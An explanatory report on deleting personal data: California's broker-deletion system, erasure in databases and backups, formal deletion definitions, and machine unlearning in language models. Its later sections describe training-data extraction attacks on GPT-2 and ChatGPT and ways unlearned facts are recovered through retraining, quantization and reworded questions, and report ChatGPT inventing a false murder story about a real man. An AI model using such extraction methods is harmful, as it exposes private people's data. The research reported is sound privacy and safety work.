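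A broker has to pass the deletion on to its service providers and contractors, but CalPrivacy's instructions do not extend this duty to customers who bought Hanna's data before she made her request. A buyer that is itself a registered broker will receive her request through DROP, but an insurer or AI developer that bought the same file will not. Brokers now have to state in the registry whether they sold data to or shared it with certain groups in the past year, including AI developers and government agencies. Hanna could use these statements to see where copies may have gone, although CalPrivacy warns in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that some brokers have filed incorrect information.

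DROP is open only to current California residents. Someone who leaves the state can't make a new request, even if brokers collected most of their data while they lived there. Parents can act for their children, but nobody can use DROP to delete the records of a person who has died.

### Other states and Congress

Vermont, Texas and Oregon also have broker registries, but only California ran a central deletion service when Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reviewed the laws at the end of July 2026. Van Kempen and colleagues list New Jersey and Connecticut among the states that have moved towards registration. A registry gives residents a list of companies to write to, but they would still face the 25 hours of forms. More states may follow, since California is working with others to pass data broker laws, according to *May flowers bring fresh insight from CalPrivacy*, a summary by the law firm Alston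 & Bird.

A federal bill, also called the DELETE Act, was proposed in 2022 and again in 2023 but did not pass. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission run a national version of the single request. A more recent bill, the SECURE Data Act, would require brokers to register, according to van Kempen and colleagues. Registration alone would not let people delete their records with a single request, but a national list of brokers would make a single-request system easier to build.

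Congress could also weaken California's Delete Act. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that in April 2026 House Republicans proposed a federal privacy law that would override state privacy laws and would not let individuals sue companies that broke it. Depending on its final wording, such a law could end the Delete Act's protections before the first audits in 2028.

Europe has neither a registry of brokers nor a single request, although some academics have suggested copying California's registry.

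## Deleting records from databases and backups, and proving it

When a company agrees to erase Hanna's data, it has to find every copy. Large services copy each record many times so that they run fast and survive breakdowns, and an ordinary delete command reaches only some of these copies. A well-designed system can remove nearly all of them within a few months, but Hanna can't check whether they are gone, and the company itself may be wrong about it.

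### One post in a large system

Suppose Hanna once wrote on the social network that her hand had gone numb again, and she now deletes the post. The network keeps the post in its main database and in replicas, which are live copies on other servers. Caches also hold it so that popular pages load quickly. The search system indexes its words, logs may contain its text, and analytics tables record who viewed it. Outside companies that handle data for the network, which European law calls processors, may also have copies. Each backup preserves the whole database as it was on a particular night.

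When someone deletes a post, the database software usually marks it as deleted and stops showing it, but doesn't remove the text immediately because records are stored in large files that take time to rewrite. It removes the text later, when it next cleans up the file. Until then, someone with access to the file itself could still read the post.

In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) traced the copies of a record inside Elasticsearch, a widely used search system. Its delete command hid the record from users but left copies in several places.

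| Copy | How long it stays after a delete command | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Until the software next merges its files | Force a merge |
| Caches | Until other data displace it | Empty the whole cache |
| Log of recent changes | Until the software clears the log | Force it to clear the log |
| Event logs | No limit | Search the text files and cut the record out |
| Backup snapshots | No limit | Restore the snapshot elsewhere, delete the record, make a new snapshot |

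A replica deletes the record almost as soon as the main server does, but it has caches and logs of its own.

Sun and colleagues wrote a program that carried out all these steps and tested it on 36 million posts from a programming forum. Emptying the caches slowed the system to 50–60% of its normal speed for a few seconds, and rebuilding one snapshot took about 24 minutes. They considered this overhead small and recommended building a command for this into Elasticsearch. But a company that keeps nightly snapshots for 90 days would need about 36 hours to rebuild them all, and its database might be far larger than the 33 gigabytes in the test. It could save time by handling many people's requests together, but most companies would probably rather let old backups expire.

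Copies outside the main system are easy to forget. Sun and colleagues describe a Swedish case in which the phone company Rebtel granted a request to erase an email address and then kept sending marketing to it. A Danish municipality used a data processor whose software offered no way to delete data on demand.

Companies often sort analytics tables by date rather than by person, so the network might have to read years of files in full to find every row about Hanna.

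### Rules that travel with the data

A programmer who adds a feature to a social network may create a new kind of record and forget to write the code that deletes it, and nobody notices because nothing breaks. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook tried to prevent this with a system that attaches deletion rules to each type of data.

DELF's deletion rules apply to the links between records. If a link is "deep", deleting the record at one end also deletes the record at the other. If it is "shallow", DELF deletes the link but keeps the record at the other end. Suppose Hanna deletes her account, which has a deep link to her post and a shallow link, her "like", to a friend's photo. DELF deletes the post and the "like" but keeps the photo. Another type of rule deletes a shared record when the last link to it is gone. DELF hides the account at once, then follows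 the links in the background until it has deleted everything the rules cover.

Before deletion rules were compulsory, 40 Instagram developers created 70 new types of link over about three months in 2019 and forgot to handle deletion for 56 of them. When developers had to choose a rule, an expert found mistakes in only 8 of 334 choices. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues estimated that even at that rate, Facebook's developers were introducing about two wrong rules a day.

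DELF therefore also looks for mistakes. For instance, if the software always creates a link at the same time as the record it leads to, the two probably belong together and the link should be deep. In about a year, DELF found 3,266 links that developers had failed to cover. One led to a list of pages that a type of user had recently viewed, and the list stayed on Facebook's servers after those users deleted their accounts. Such a list would help anyone trying to infer the users' interests, and few users would have known to ask about it.

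These results come from Facebook's own engineers, and outsiders can't repeat them. DELF also covers only databases where it can look up and delete a single record, so it doesn't solve deletion from analytics tables. But the study is strong evidence that a company can intend to delete everything and still fail thousands of times.

### A backup that brings the post back

Facebook's policy in 2020 gave it 90 days to complete most deletions, and backups could then hold the data for up to 90 more. Google Cloud promised to remove all copies within 180 days, according to Sun and colleagues. Companies have a good reason for the delay. In October 2019, a bug let Instagram users delete about 17,000 photos that belonged to other people, and Facebook could restore them because it still had the data.

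Scheduled expiry is the simplest way to clear a backup. The company leaves the backup untouched and destroys it after a fixed time. This works only if nobody restores the backup first. In the example below, the network keeps each nightly backup for 90 days, and the deletion log lists each deleted post's number.

| Day | What happens | Hanna's post without a deletion log | Hanna's post with a deletion log |
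|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | The network makes its nightly backup | In the database and the backup | In the database and the backup |
| 0 | Hanna deletes the post, and the network removes it from its live systems | Only in the backup | Only in the backup, with its number in the log |
| 60 | Criminals destroy the database and the newer backups, so the network restores the backup from day −1 | Back in the database | Back until the network deletes every post listed in the log |
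| 89 | The backup from day −1 expires | Still in the database and in every new backup | Gone |

Normally, a company restores a recent backup and then repeats all the changes made since, including deletions. If it has lost the record of those changes or can't trust it, and has no separate deletion log, the post stays in the restored copy indefinitely, because that copy has no expiry date and the network's staff believe they dealt with Hanna's request two months ago.

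The network has to store the log outside the database, or restoring the old backup would also restore an old version of the log. It must keep each entry for at least as long as any backup that contains the post. The log needs only the post's number, not its text. Sun and colleagues report that Belgium's authority reprimanded a company for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs.

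Half of the authorities that responded on backups in the EDPB's 2025 survey raised concerns. Many controllers had no steps for handling individual deletion requests in backups and relied on expiry or on new backups overwriting old ones. Others processed every request by hand, and some said they had trouble deleting data from older systems or large cloud services.

The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always wise, since an organisation may need an intact copy after an attack. If the backup is left unchanged, the EDPB expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and, as far as possible, apply them again to any system restored from it. But the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and the EDPB has not yet explained what that means for backups, so a company could argue that it complies whether it keeps them for a month or for two years.

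### Overwriting data and destroying keys

Some controllers in the survey overwrote the personal data in their backups with random characters, which the EDPB listed as a good practice. This keeps the structure intact, so the rest of the backup should still work, but it removes only the copies that the controller finds. Overwriting can also fail on a modern solid-state drive, which may write the new characters in a different place and leave the old data readable for a while.

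Saxony-Anhalt's data protection authority told small businesses in September 2026 that moving a file to the recycle bin does not count as deletion (Rijo, 2026, *Saxony-Anhalt regulator says recycle bin does not count as GDPR deletion*).

A company can avoid searching for copies if it encrypts the data from the start. Suppose the network stores Hanna's posts only in encrypted form, using a key unique to her. When she asks for erasure, the network destroys the key, and her posts become unreadable in every replica and backup at once. This also works for analytics tables if the network encrypted her rows with the same key when it wrote them.

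Cohn-Gordon and colleagues used a version of this method for the logs that let Facebook reverse mistaken deletions. The databases holding these logs made their own backups, which would have kept the data longer than Facebook's policy allowed. DELF therefore encrypted the logs with a key that changed every day, held each key only in memory, and discarded it after 90 days. Because everyone's logs from a given day share a key, the company can't discard it to erase one person's data early without losing everyone else's from that day.

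Destroying a key doesn't erase the posts it encrypted if a copy of the key survives, for example in a backup of the key management system. It also leaves behind any text that the software decrypted and copied into a cache or log. The encrypted posts still exist too, so someone could store them and draw inferences from them years later if the encryption becomes breakable. A strong modern cipher is unlikely to fail soon, so careless handling of keys is probably the greater risk.

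### Masking a name instead of deleting the record

Many controllers in the survey anonymised data when people asked for erasure, often to keep it for statistics. The quality of anonymisation varied widely. Some controllers only pseudonymised the records or masked part of them, which the EDPB says does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some large organisations used weaker methods than mid-sized ones.

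If the supermarket changes "Hanna Visser" to "H**** V*****" but keeps her birth date, postcode and purchases, it hides her name from a casual reader but leaves almost everything someone would need to identify her or infer an illness. Similarly, a Danish taxi company claimed to have anonymised about nine million rides but kept customers' phone numbers, because its database used them to connect the records. Denmark's authority did not accept the database's design as an excuse, and Sun and colleagues report that it ordered the company to change the design. The French shop Brico Privé did even less. When people asked for erasure, it deactivated their accounts but kept the data, and the French authority fined it €500,000.

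Whether a record counts as anonymous can depend on who has it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, but kept the key. Some of them complained to the EU institutions' privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

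The court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the writers, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal data for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell the writers about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and could identify all of them.

By the same reasoning, a supermarket that stores Hanna's purchases under a code and keeps the key still has to erase them if she has a valid claim. An analytics firm that can't identify her may also have to erase them. If it analyses the purchases on the supermarket's behalf, they count as personal data for the firm too, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

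Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes that the Board adopted these guidelines as a draft in July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October. The guidelines set three tests, which are roughly whether someone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or use it to infer something about that person. Data can safely count as anonymous if they pass all three, and may still qualify after further analysis if they fail one. An organisation can apply the tests separately to each likely holder of the data, based on what that holder could realistically do, or use a simpler, stricter version that ignores differences between holders.

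Detailed records about individuals are the most likely to fail the anonymity assessment. A table showing that 4,000 customers bought wrist supports last year may pass, while ten years of one customer's purchases probably won't, even without a name. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment periodically. This is sensible because language models have made identification much cheaper, but a company that has already published the data can't withdraw every copy if the data later fails.

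The guidelines leave open whether anonymisation satisfies an erasure request, and the Board states that they do not interpret laws requiring an organisation to erase the original data. One reason to doubt that it does is that the Court of Justice, in a 2017 case about examination scripts, treated erasing a script as destroying it. Another is that anonymising data is itself a use of the data that needs its own legal basis. Greece's authority reprimanded the insurer AXA for anonymising customers' data so that it could keep them after a deletion deadline or request. However, Hanna would have no right left to enforce once the data were truly anonymous.

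### What it means for nothing to remain

An engineer who wants to delete everything about Hanna needs to know what "everything" includes. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) proposed a precise standard, under which the data holder's memory and everything the rest of the world has received from the holder should look, after a deletion, as if the person had never taken part.

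The definition compares two versions of events. In the real one, Hanna gives the company data and later has them deleted. In the ideal one, she never contacts the company, and everyone else follows the same rules of behaviour as before. An examiner D then sees the company's memory and its communication with everyone else, and answers 1 for "Hanna took part" or 0 for "she did not". The company complies if, for every possible examiner,

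|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε

where Pr means probability and ε is so small that it makes no practical difference. If an examiner answers 1 in 30% of cases when Hanna took part and in 30% of cases when she didn't, the answer reveals nothing about her.

This is much harder than deleting a row. Suppose a forum numbers its members in order and Hanna is number 5,001. After she leaves, the list jumps from 5,000 to 5,002, so an examiner can tell that someone is missing. The forum could fix this with a "history-independent" design, in which the layout of the memory depends only on the current contents and not on the order in which people joined or left. The company would also have to delete the label "likely to change jobs", because it would not have computed that label if Hanna had never taken part. Garg and colleagues thought this went further than the GDPR, which in their reading requires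 the deletion of data but not of everything derived from them. (A label about an identifiable person is itself personal data, so the gap is smaller than they suggested.)

The definition is too strict for any service on which people see each other's posts. Once another member has read Hanna's film comment, the world no longer looks as if she never wrote it, so no public forum could comply. Garg and colleagues offered a version for companies that share data with others who also delete properly. They also acknowledged that a company might reasonably keep a record that it had deleted something, as long as the record didn't show what was deleted.

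Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, tried to separate deletion from secrecy. Their definition requires that the company's memory can be reconstructed from what everyone else has already seen, so the company may keep nothing about Hanna that only it knows. This lets a forum comply, but Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, showed that it allows too much. A forum that records who has read each comment could keep all of Hanna's comments that anyone had read. A company could even publish its entire database and then keep it, since nothing in it would still be secret.

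Cohen and colleagues proposed a test based on control. After Hanna deletes her comment, the data the forum still stores must be something that other people's messages alone could plausibly have produced. The forum therefore has to delete her comment, however many people have read it. If another member, Bob, copied the comment into his own post, the forum may keep that post, because Bob's message alone could have produced it.

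This seems closest to what people expect when they delete something from a public site. But even a perfect deletion might do little to prevent inference, because Bob's post still contains Hanna's words, and a language model can draw the same conclusions from them.

### Why outsiders can rarely check

All these definitions assume an honest company that wants to know whether its system works. They can't expose a dishonest one, because it could always make a secret copy before deleting the original. Garg and colleagues note that proof of deletion is impossible in general. The exceptions require unusual conditions, such as a known limit on how much the company can store or data held in a quantum computer.

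To meet a realistic standard of proof, the company would need a complete list of the systems and processors that might have Hanna's data, a record that each had deleted it, and the date the last backup expires. Someone independent would then have to search those systems. An auditor could also plant records of an invented customer, request their erasure, and look for them in caches, logs and restored backups. Both the search and the test would cover only the systems on the list.

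Godin and Lamontagne suggested that a company publish its code together with a program that reconstructs its memory without the deleted data. An auditor could then run experiments that could reveal honest mistakes, but would still have to trust that the company uses the published code and has no other database.

Hanna can do far less to check the deletion. She can see that her post has disappeared from the website, and she can make an access request a few months later. But if the company's search missed a copy when it deleted her data, the same search will probably miss it again when the company answers her request. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify erasures and be able to demonstrate them, which gives an authority evidence to inspect but doesn't give Hanna access to it.

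Sun and colleagues studied 205 official European decisions about the right to erasure from the GDPR's first five years. Most concerned problems that the person requesting erasure could see, such as a missing reply or a bad reason for refusal. Failures inside databases and connected systems appeared much less often, probably in part because they are harder to detect. In 17 cases, the controller had told someone that it had erased their data when it had done nothing, and other false confirmations may have gone undetected.

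### Deletions that give themselves away

A deletion can reveal the record it removes if someone can compare the data before and after. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, illustrate this with a system that discloses a total. Suppose Hanna's employer runs a health scheme, and a web page shows that its 40 members have claimed a total of €1,312 for physiotherapy. Hanna leaves and has her data erased, and the page now shows €1,265 for 39 members. A colleague who saw both totals and knows that she left can work out that she had claimed €47.

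The company could prevent this by updating the total only after several people have left, or by adding a little random noise to each figure. Gao and colleagues showed that comparing two versions of a trained AI model can reveal deleted data in a similar way. They also proposed a weaker standard than that of Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan. Their standard allows outsiders to learn that a deletion happened, but not what it removed.

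On a public site, a deletion can itself reveal information. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) describes people who hunt for deleted posts on a large scale, because a deletion suggests that the post might damage its author. Someone who saved all of Hanna's forum comments in May could check them again in June. If 300 remain and the only four missing ones mention her hand, the deletions show which comments matter. The paper proposes hiding real deletions among decoys. Hanna could do something similar by deleting many ordinary comments at the same time, or her whole account.

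Automatic expiry avoids the problem more neatly. If the forum removed every comment after a year, an observer who noticed that the four comments were gone could infer only how old they were.

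## Removing a person's data from a trained AI model

An AI company may have copied Hanna's forum comments before the forum deleted them, and trained a language model on them. Deleting the company's copy doesn't change the model, which can keep traces of her data. The company can reliably remove those traces by retraining the model without her data, but that costs far too much to do for one person. Cheaper methods exist, but in many tests they only stopped the model from repeating a fact, and testers could still extract it another way.

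### What training leaves behind

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. During training, software has the model predict the next word of a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training on one of Hanna's comments changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and later texts change the same weights again, so no single weight holds her comment.

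Even so, models memorise some text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. The model could reproduce a passage even if it appeared in only one training document. In 2023, a team including Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually produced training text instead, and the team recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

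A model can also learn a fact without memorising any sentence. If a newspaper article, a patients' newsletter and a blog all connect Hanna with a neurologist, the model may output the connection in words that appear in none of them. To remove the fact, the company has to find every source, because the model may learn it again from any one that remains.

A model also learns general patterns from millions of people's texts, such as that someone who complains of numb fingers and asks about keyboards may have a trapped nerve. Removing Hanna's comments would hardly affect this pattern, because so many other people contributed to it, and the model could still apply it to whatever she has left online. Erasure can target memorised text and repeated facts about her, but not the pattern, because it isn't information about her until someone uses it on her.

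OpenAI told Canadian regulators that ChatGPT's answers are unlikely to include details about private individuals because such people appear so rarely in the training data (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). That is plausible for an ordinary question about Hanna, but the experiments with GPT-2 show that appearing rarely doesn't reliably protect her from someone who deliberately tries to extract training text.

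### Whether a model contains personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR can apply to the model itself if its weights contain personal data about Hanna. Otherwise, she can only ask the company to erase its training files and to stop the model from producing certain outputs.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a July 2024 discussion paper. The authority argued that a language model contains no personal data because training breaks text into fragments and stores only mathematical relations between them. It maintained this view despite attacks that extract training text, because it considered the effort they require disproportionate. On this view, Hanna still has rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the company still has to follow the GDPR when it trains a model. But unlawful training would not in itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

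The EDPB disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024, which it issued in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's authority. The Board held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about a person from it, and also very unlikely that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. Authorities apply the usual test, which considers the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. If a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the Board accepts that the GDPR would no longer cover the use of the model.

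Hamburg's point about fragments is weaker than its point about effort. A compressed photograph doesn't contain a visible face either, and what matters is whether someone can recover the face. But the effort needed can fall as tools improve, so a model can stop being anonymous, just as a dataset can. By then, people may have downloaded thousands of copies.

Courts have since faced a similar question in copyright cases and reached different results. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because the models reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich reasoning fits the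 EDPB's approach because both depend on what someone can extract from the model.

### Complaints about false statements

The best-known complaints about chatbots and personal data concern events that never happened. Fortune (2025) reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had also tried to kill a third. This was false, but the answer included his full name and details resembling his real life.

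With the help of noyb, he complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model to stop producing such results. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT since he asked his question, and it no longer gives that answer. noyb argues that the false information may still be in the training data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

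However, there may never have been a false record to erase. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a model that invents a fact is not repeating an error from its training data. Erasing every page about Holmen might therefore have left ChatGPT just as likely to invent a story about him. His complaint may also have created a new risk, because news reports about it put his name next to the word "murder", and future models may learn from them.

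Jansen also argues that whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a strong case by that test, since ChatGPT presented the story as fact. His case would be harder to make if a user had asked for a crime novel with him as the villain.

An older complaint concerns a person in Austria. noyb filed it in April 2024 over inaccurate data in ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI's failure to give full access to the person's data. The Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and Ireland's authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The complaint was still pending at the end of 2025.

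In Poland, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik found errors in a biography that ChatGPT had written of him. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, when he asked for a correction, OpenAI first blocked requests that mentioned him, which he had not asked for, and then told him it could not correct the errors. UODO, the Polish data protection authority, opened a case in 2023. In May 2025, its president expected a decision within weeks, according to Newman (2025), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*, but UODO appears not to have issued one by December 2026.

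Only Italy's authority issued a fine. In November 2024, it ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million, partly for failing to identify a legal basis before training the models behind ChatGPT. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which Ireland's authority recognised as that base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian case formally began.

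The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and said the authority should have transferred the case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

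Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now largely responsible for settling the open questions. It is also handling Holmen's complaint, which was still pending in November 2026. noyb's log of the case has no entry after June 2025. In September 2026, the Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which presents lessons from five years of supervising AI products. The document has sections on the right to object and on data minimisation, but none on erasure.

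### Blocking the answer

OpenAI told Canadian regulators that removing one person's information from a trained model is not currently feasible. Instead, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company adds the person's details to a blocklist, which keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers, and filters them out of the data for future models.

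OpenAI grants a removal request only if it can verify that the information relates to the requester and nobody else. Several people are probably called Hanna Visser, so OpenAI might refuse a request from one of them unless the text also contained her email address or phone number. If it blocked the name anyway, ChatGPT would stop answering questions about everyone who has it.

A blocklist works quickly and stops most casual users, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who gets past the filter has the full model. A filter for "Hanna Visser" may also miss an answer that gives her nickname, employer and street. Blocking a name can also draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to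 prison for bribery. People who had never heard of him then looked up why his name was blocked.

Besides using the blocklist, OpenAI trains its models to refuse to reveal private details such as home addresses. It told the regulators that this worked 98% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4 in its own tests, but supplied no evidence for these figures. The regulators also found that OpenAI defined private information more narrowly than the law does. For instance, it had no measurements for opinions or rumours about people.

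Replacing old models may protect Hanna's privacy more than any filter. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and says it used a new tool to mask names, phone numbers and other identifiers in the current models' training data. If the tool works well, each new generation will lack many of the personal details that earlier models learned. But masking her name leaves other clues in her comments, such as the dog and the night shift. Open-weight models also can't be fully retired, because anyone can download and keep them.

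The federal commissioner considered the case conditionally resolved because of these changes and OpenAI's further promises. The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta did not, because OpenAI had no valid consent for the data it had collected from the web and no way to get that consent. None of OpenAI's promises involves removing anyone's data from an existing model.

### Training again, whole or in shards

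Retraining without Hanna's data removes memorised text and any fact the model learned only from her data. For a large model it takes weeks or months and can cost many millions of dollars, so a company could not do it for each request.

*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a design that needs less retraining. The company divides the training data into separate parts called shards, trains one small model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by a vote. If Hanna's data are in only one of 20 equal shards, the company retrains only that shard's model, on 5% of the data. It can save more time by storing copies of the model during training and restarting from the last copy made before the model was trained on her data.

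The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive in batches. One random request has a 19 in 20 chance of leaving a given shard unaffected, so the chance that 50 requests all leave it unaffected is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The company should therefore expect to retrain about 92% of the shards.

| Random requests in one batch | Shards to retrain, on average (of 20) | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
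| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |

Handling the 50 requests one by one would be worse. Each would take 5% of the work of retraining everything, so together they would take two and a half times that work.

These figures assume that each person's data sit in one shard. If the company scattered 30 of Hanna's comments across the shards at random, erasing them would affect 79% of the shards on average. It can avoid this by sorting comments by author, but sorting the articles and posts in which other people mention her is harder. Using thousands of shards wouldn't solve the problem either, because each model would learn from too little text to be useful. The method is much better suited to a shop predicting what customers will buy than to a company building a general chatbot.

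### Imitating a model that never had the data

Researchers mostly try to change the existing weights so that the model becomes close to one trained without the data, which they call approximate unlearning. Like the formal test for databases, its usual definition compares the real outcome with one in which the person never took part.

Training involves chance, such as the order of the texts, so running it twice gives two different models. Let A be the model after unlearning and B a model retrained without the data. The unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

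Pr[A ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B ∈ S] + δ

Pr[B ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A ∈ S] + δ

Any property a model might have must be almost equally likely after unlearning and after retraining. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

Let S be all the models that complete "Hanna Visser suffers from" with a nerve condition. Suppose 10% of retrained models would do so by guessing. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, at most about 11% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 3, the limit would be 201%, which would allow every unlearned model to do so. A company that advertises "(ε, δ)-unlearning" without giving the values of ε and δ has therefore promised very little. The second line of the definition rules out forgetting too much. A model that gave no answers about Hanna would fail, because a retrained model would still produce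 a guess.

Researchers can prove such limits for some simple models and, by adding random noise during further training, for some more complex ones. For large language models they usually settle for a goal that they can measure. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, summarise it as making a weighted sum small:

J = λ₁ · (what remains of the target) + λ₂ · (errors on everything else) + γ · (change to the weights)

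The three factors in front set how much each part matters. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the text the model should forget, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. If the company gives gradient ascent too much weight, the model becomes worse at everything else too.

### A disputed word

A low score for J doesn't show that the model resembles a retrained one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", and want to reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of training data. They would use other terms for training a model to refuse questions, replacing one answer with another, confusing the model about a topic, and filtering its output.

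They object partly to how researchers measure forgetting. Many tests count a fact as forgotten if the model stops giving the correct answer. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about Hanna would get a perfect score, even if it retained everything it had learned about her. A retrained model might do worse on the same test, because it could correctly infer that someone in Utrecht with an office job speaks Dutch.

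Some benchmarks, such as TOFU, include a retrained model for comparison. TOFU uses invented authors, so a model cannot have learned about them from other sources. Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies used TOFU's questions but left out the comparison. Other benchmarks, such as RWKU, which covers real people, have no retrained model, so they can only measure how well a method hides an answer.

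The distinction also matters for skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical solutions that the company had no right to use. After "unlearning", it no longer answers those problems but still solves similar ones. If it learned the skill from those solutions, their influence remains. Similarly, a model may stop repeating Hanna's comments and still imitate her style, or recognise it in something else she wrote.

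Companies, journalists and courts are likely to take "unlearned" to mean "deleted", so the stricter use of the word seems right. Very little would then qualify as unlearning, though. Yoon and colleagues themselves accept that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models.

### How often "forgotten" facts return

The simplest attack on unlearning is to train the model a little more. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The retraining could not have taught the model the facts it was tested on, so any improvement had to come from knowledge still in the weights. For facts learned in the original training, the model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

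Compression can have the same effect even when no one intends an attack. Companies often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper computers. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested methods for removing knowledge of some text while keeping the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the target knowledge before compression and 83% after each weight was rounded to one of 16 values. This is probably because these methods change the weights so little that rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth makes both 0.5.

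Both results concern facts, books and news articles more than private people, so the percentages may not apply to someone like Hanna. A fact that appears once in the training data could be easier to remove than a famous one.

Rewording a question requires no access to the model's weights. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove knowledge of real people from models, using facts from Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata. They tested the models by asking about each person indirectly, such as by alias, by description, through a relative or in another language. Before unlearning, the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, revealed the person in 63.9% of these tests.

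| Method | Indirect questions that still revealed the person |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% |
| OPT-OUT | 54.4% |
| LUNAR | 70.2% |
| ReGLU | 72.1% |
| SimNPO | 74.6% |
| The researchers' own method, ERUF | 20.2% |

Three of the four existing methods did worse than leaving the model alone. ReGLU is the clearest example of how a simple test can mislead. With ReGLU, the model named the person in only 1.5% of its answers in ordinary tests, but it revealed the person's identity in most of the indirect tests.

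ERUF is one of the strongest results in favour of unlearning. Most methods train a model on its answers, but ERUF works on the model's internal activity. It records this activity on questions about the person and on questions about others, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly represents the person. ERUF weakens activity in that direction, then trains a small add-on to the model to make the effect permanent. On TOFU, a statistical test could hardly distinguish the resulting model from a retrained one, and the model remained about as useful.

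The comparison favours ERUF somewhat, because Mahmood and colleagues chose the tests and nobody had tuned the other methods to resist indirect questions. ERUF also worked unevenly across models. With one small reasoning model from DeepSeek, the person's name still appeared in 45.6% of answers, and in some other models the name disappeared but words associated with the person became more likely. For the real people, the study had no retrained model to compare with. Mahmood and colleagues don't claim permanent deletion, and one in five indirect questions still drew out the information.

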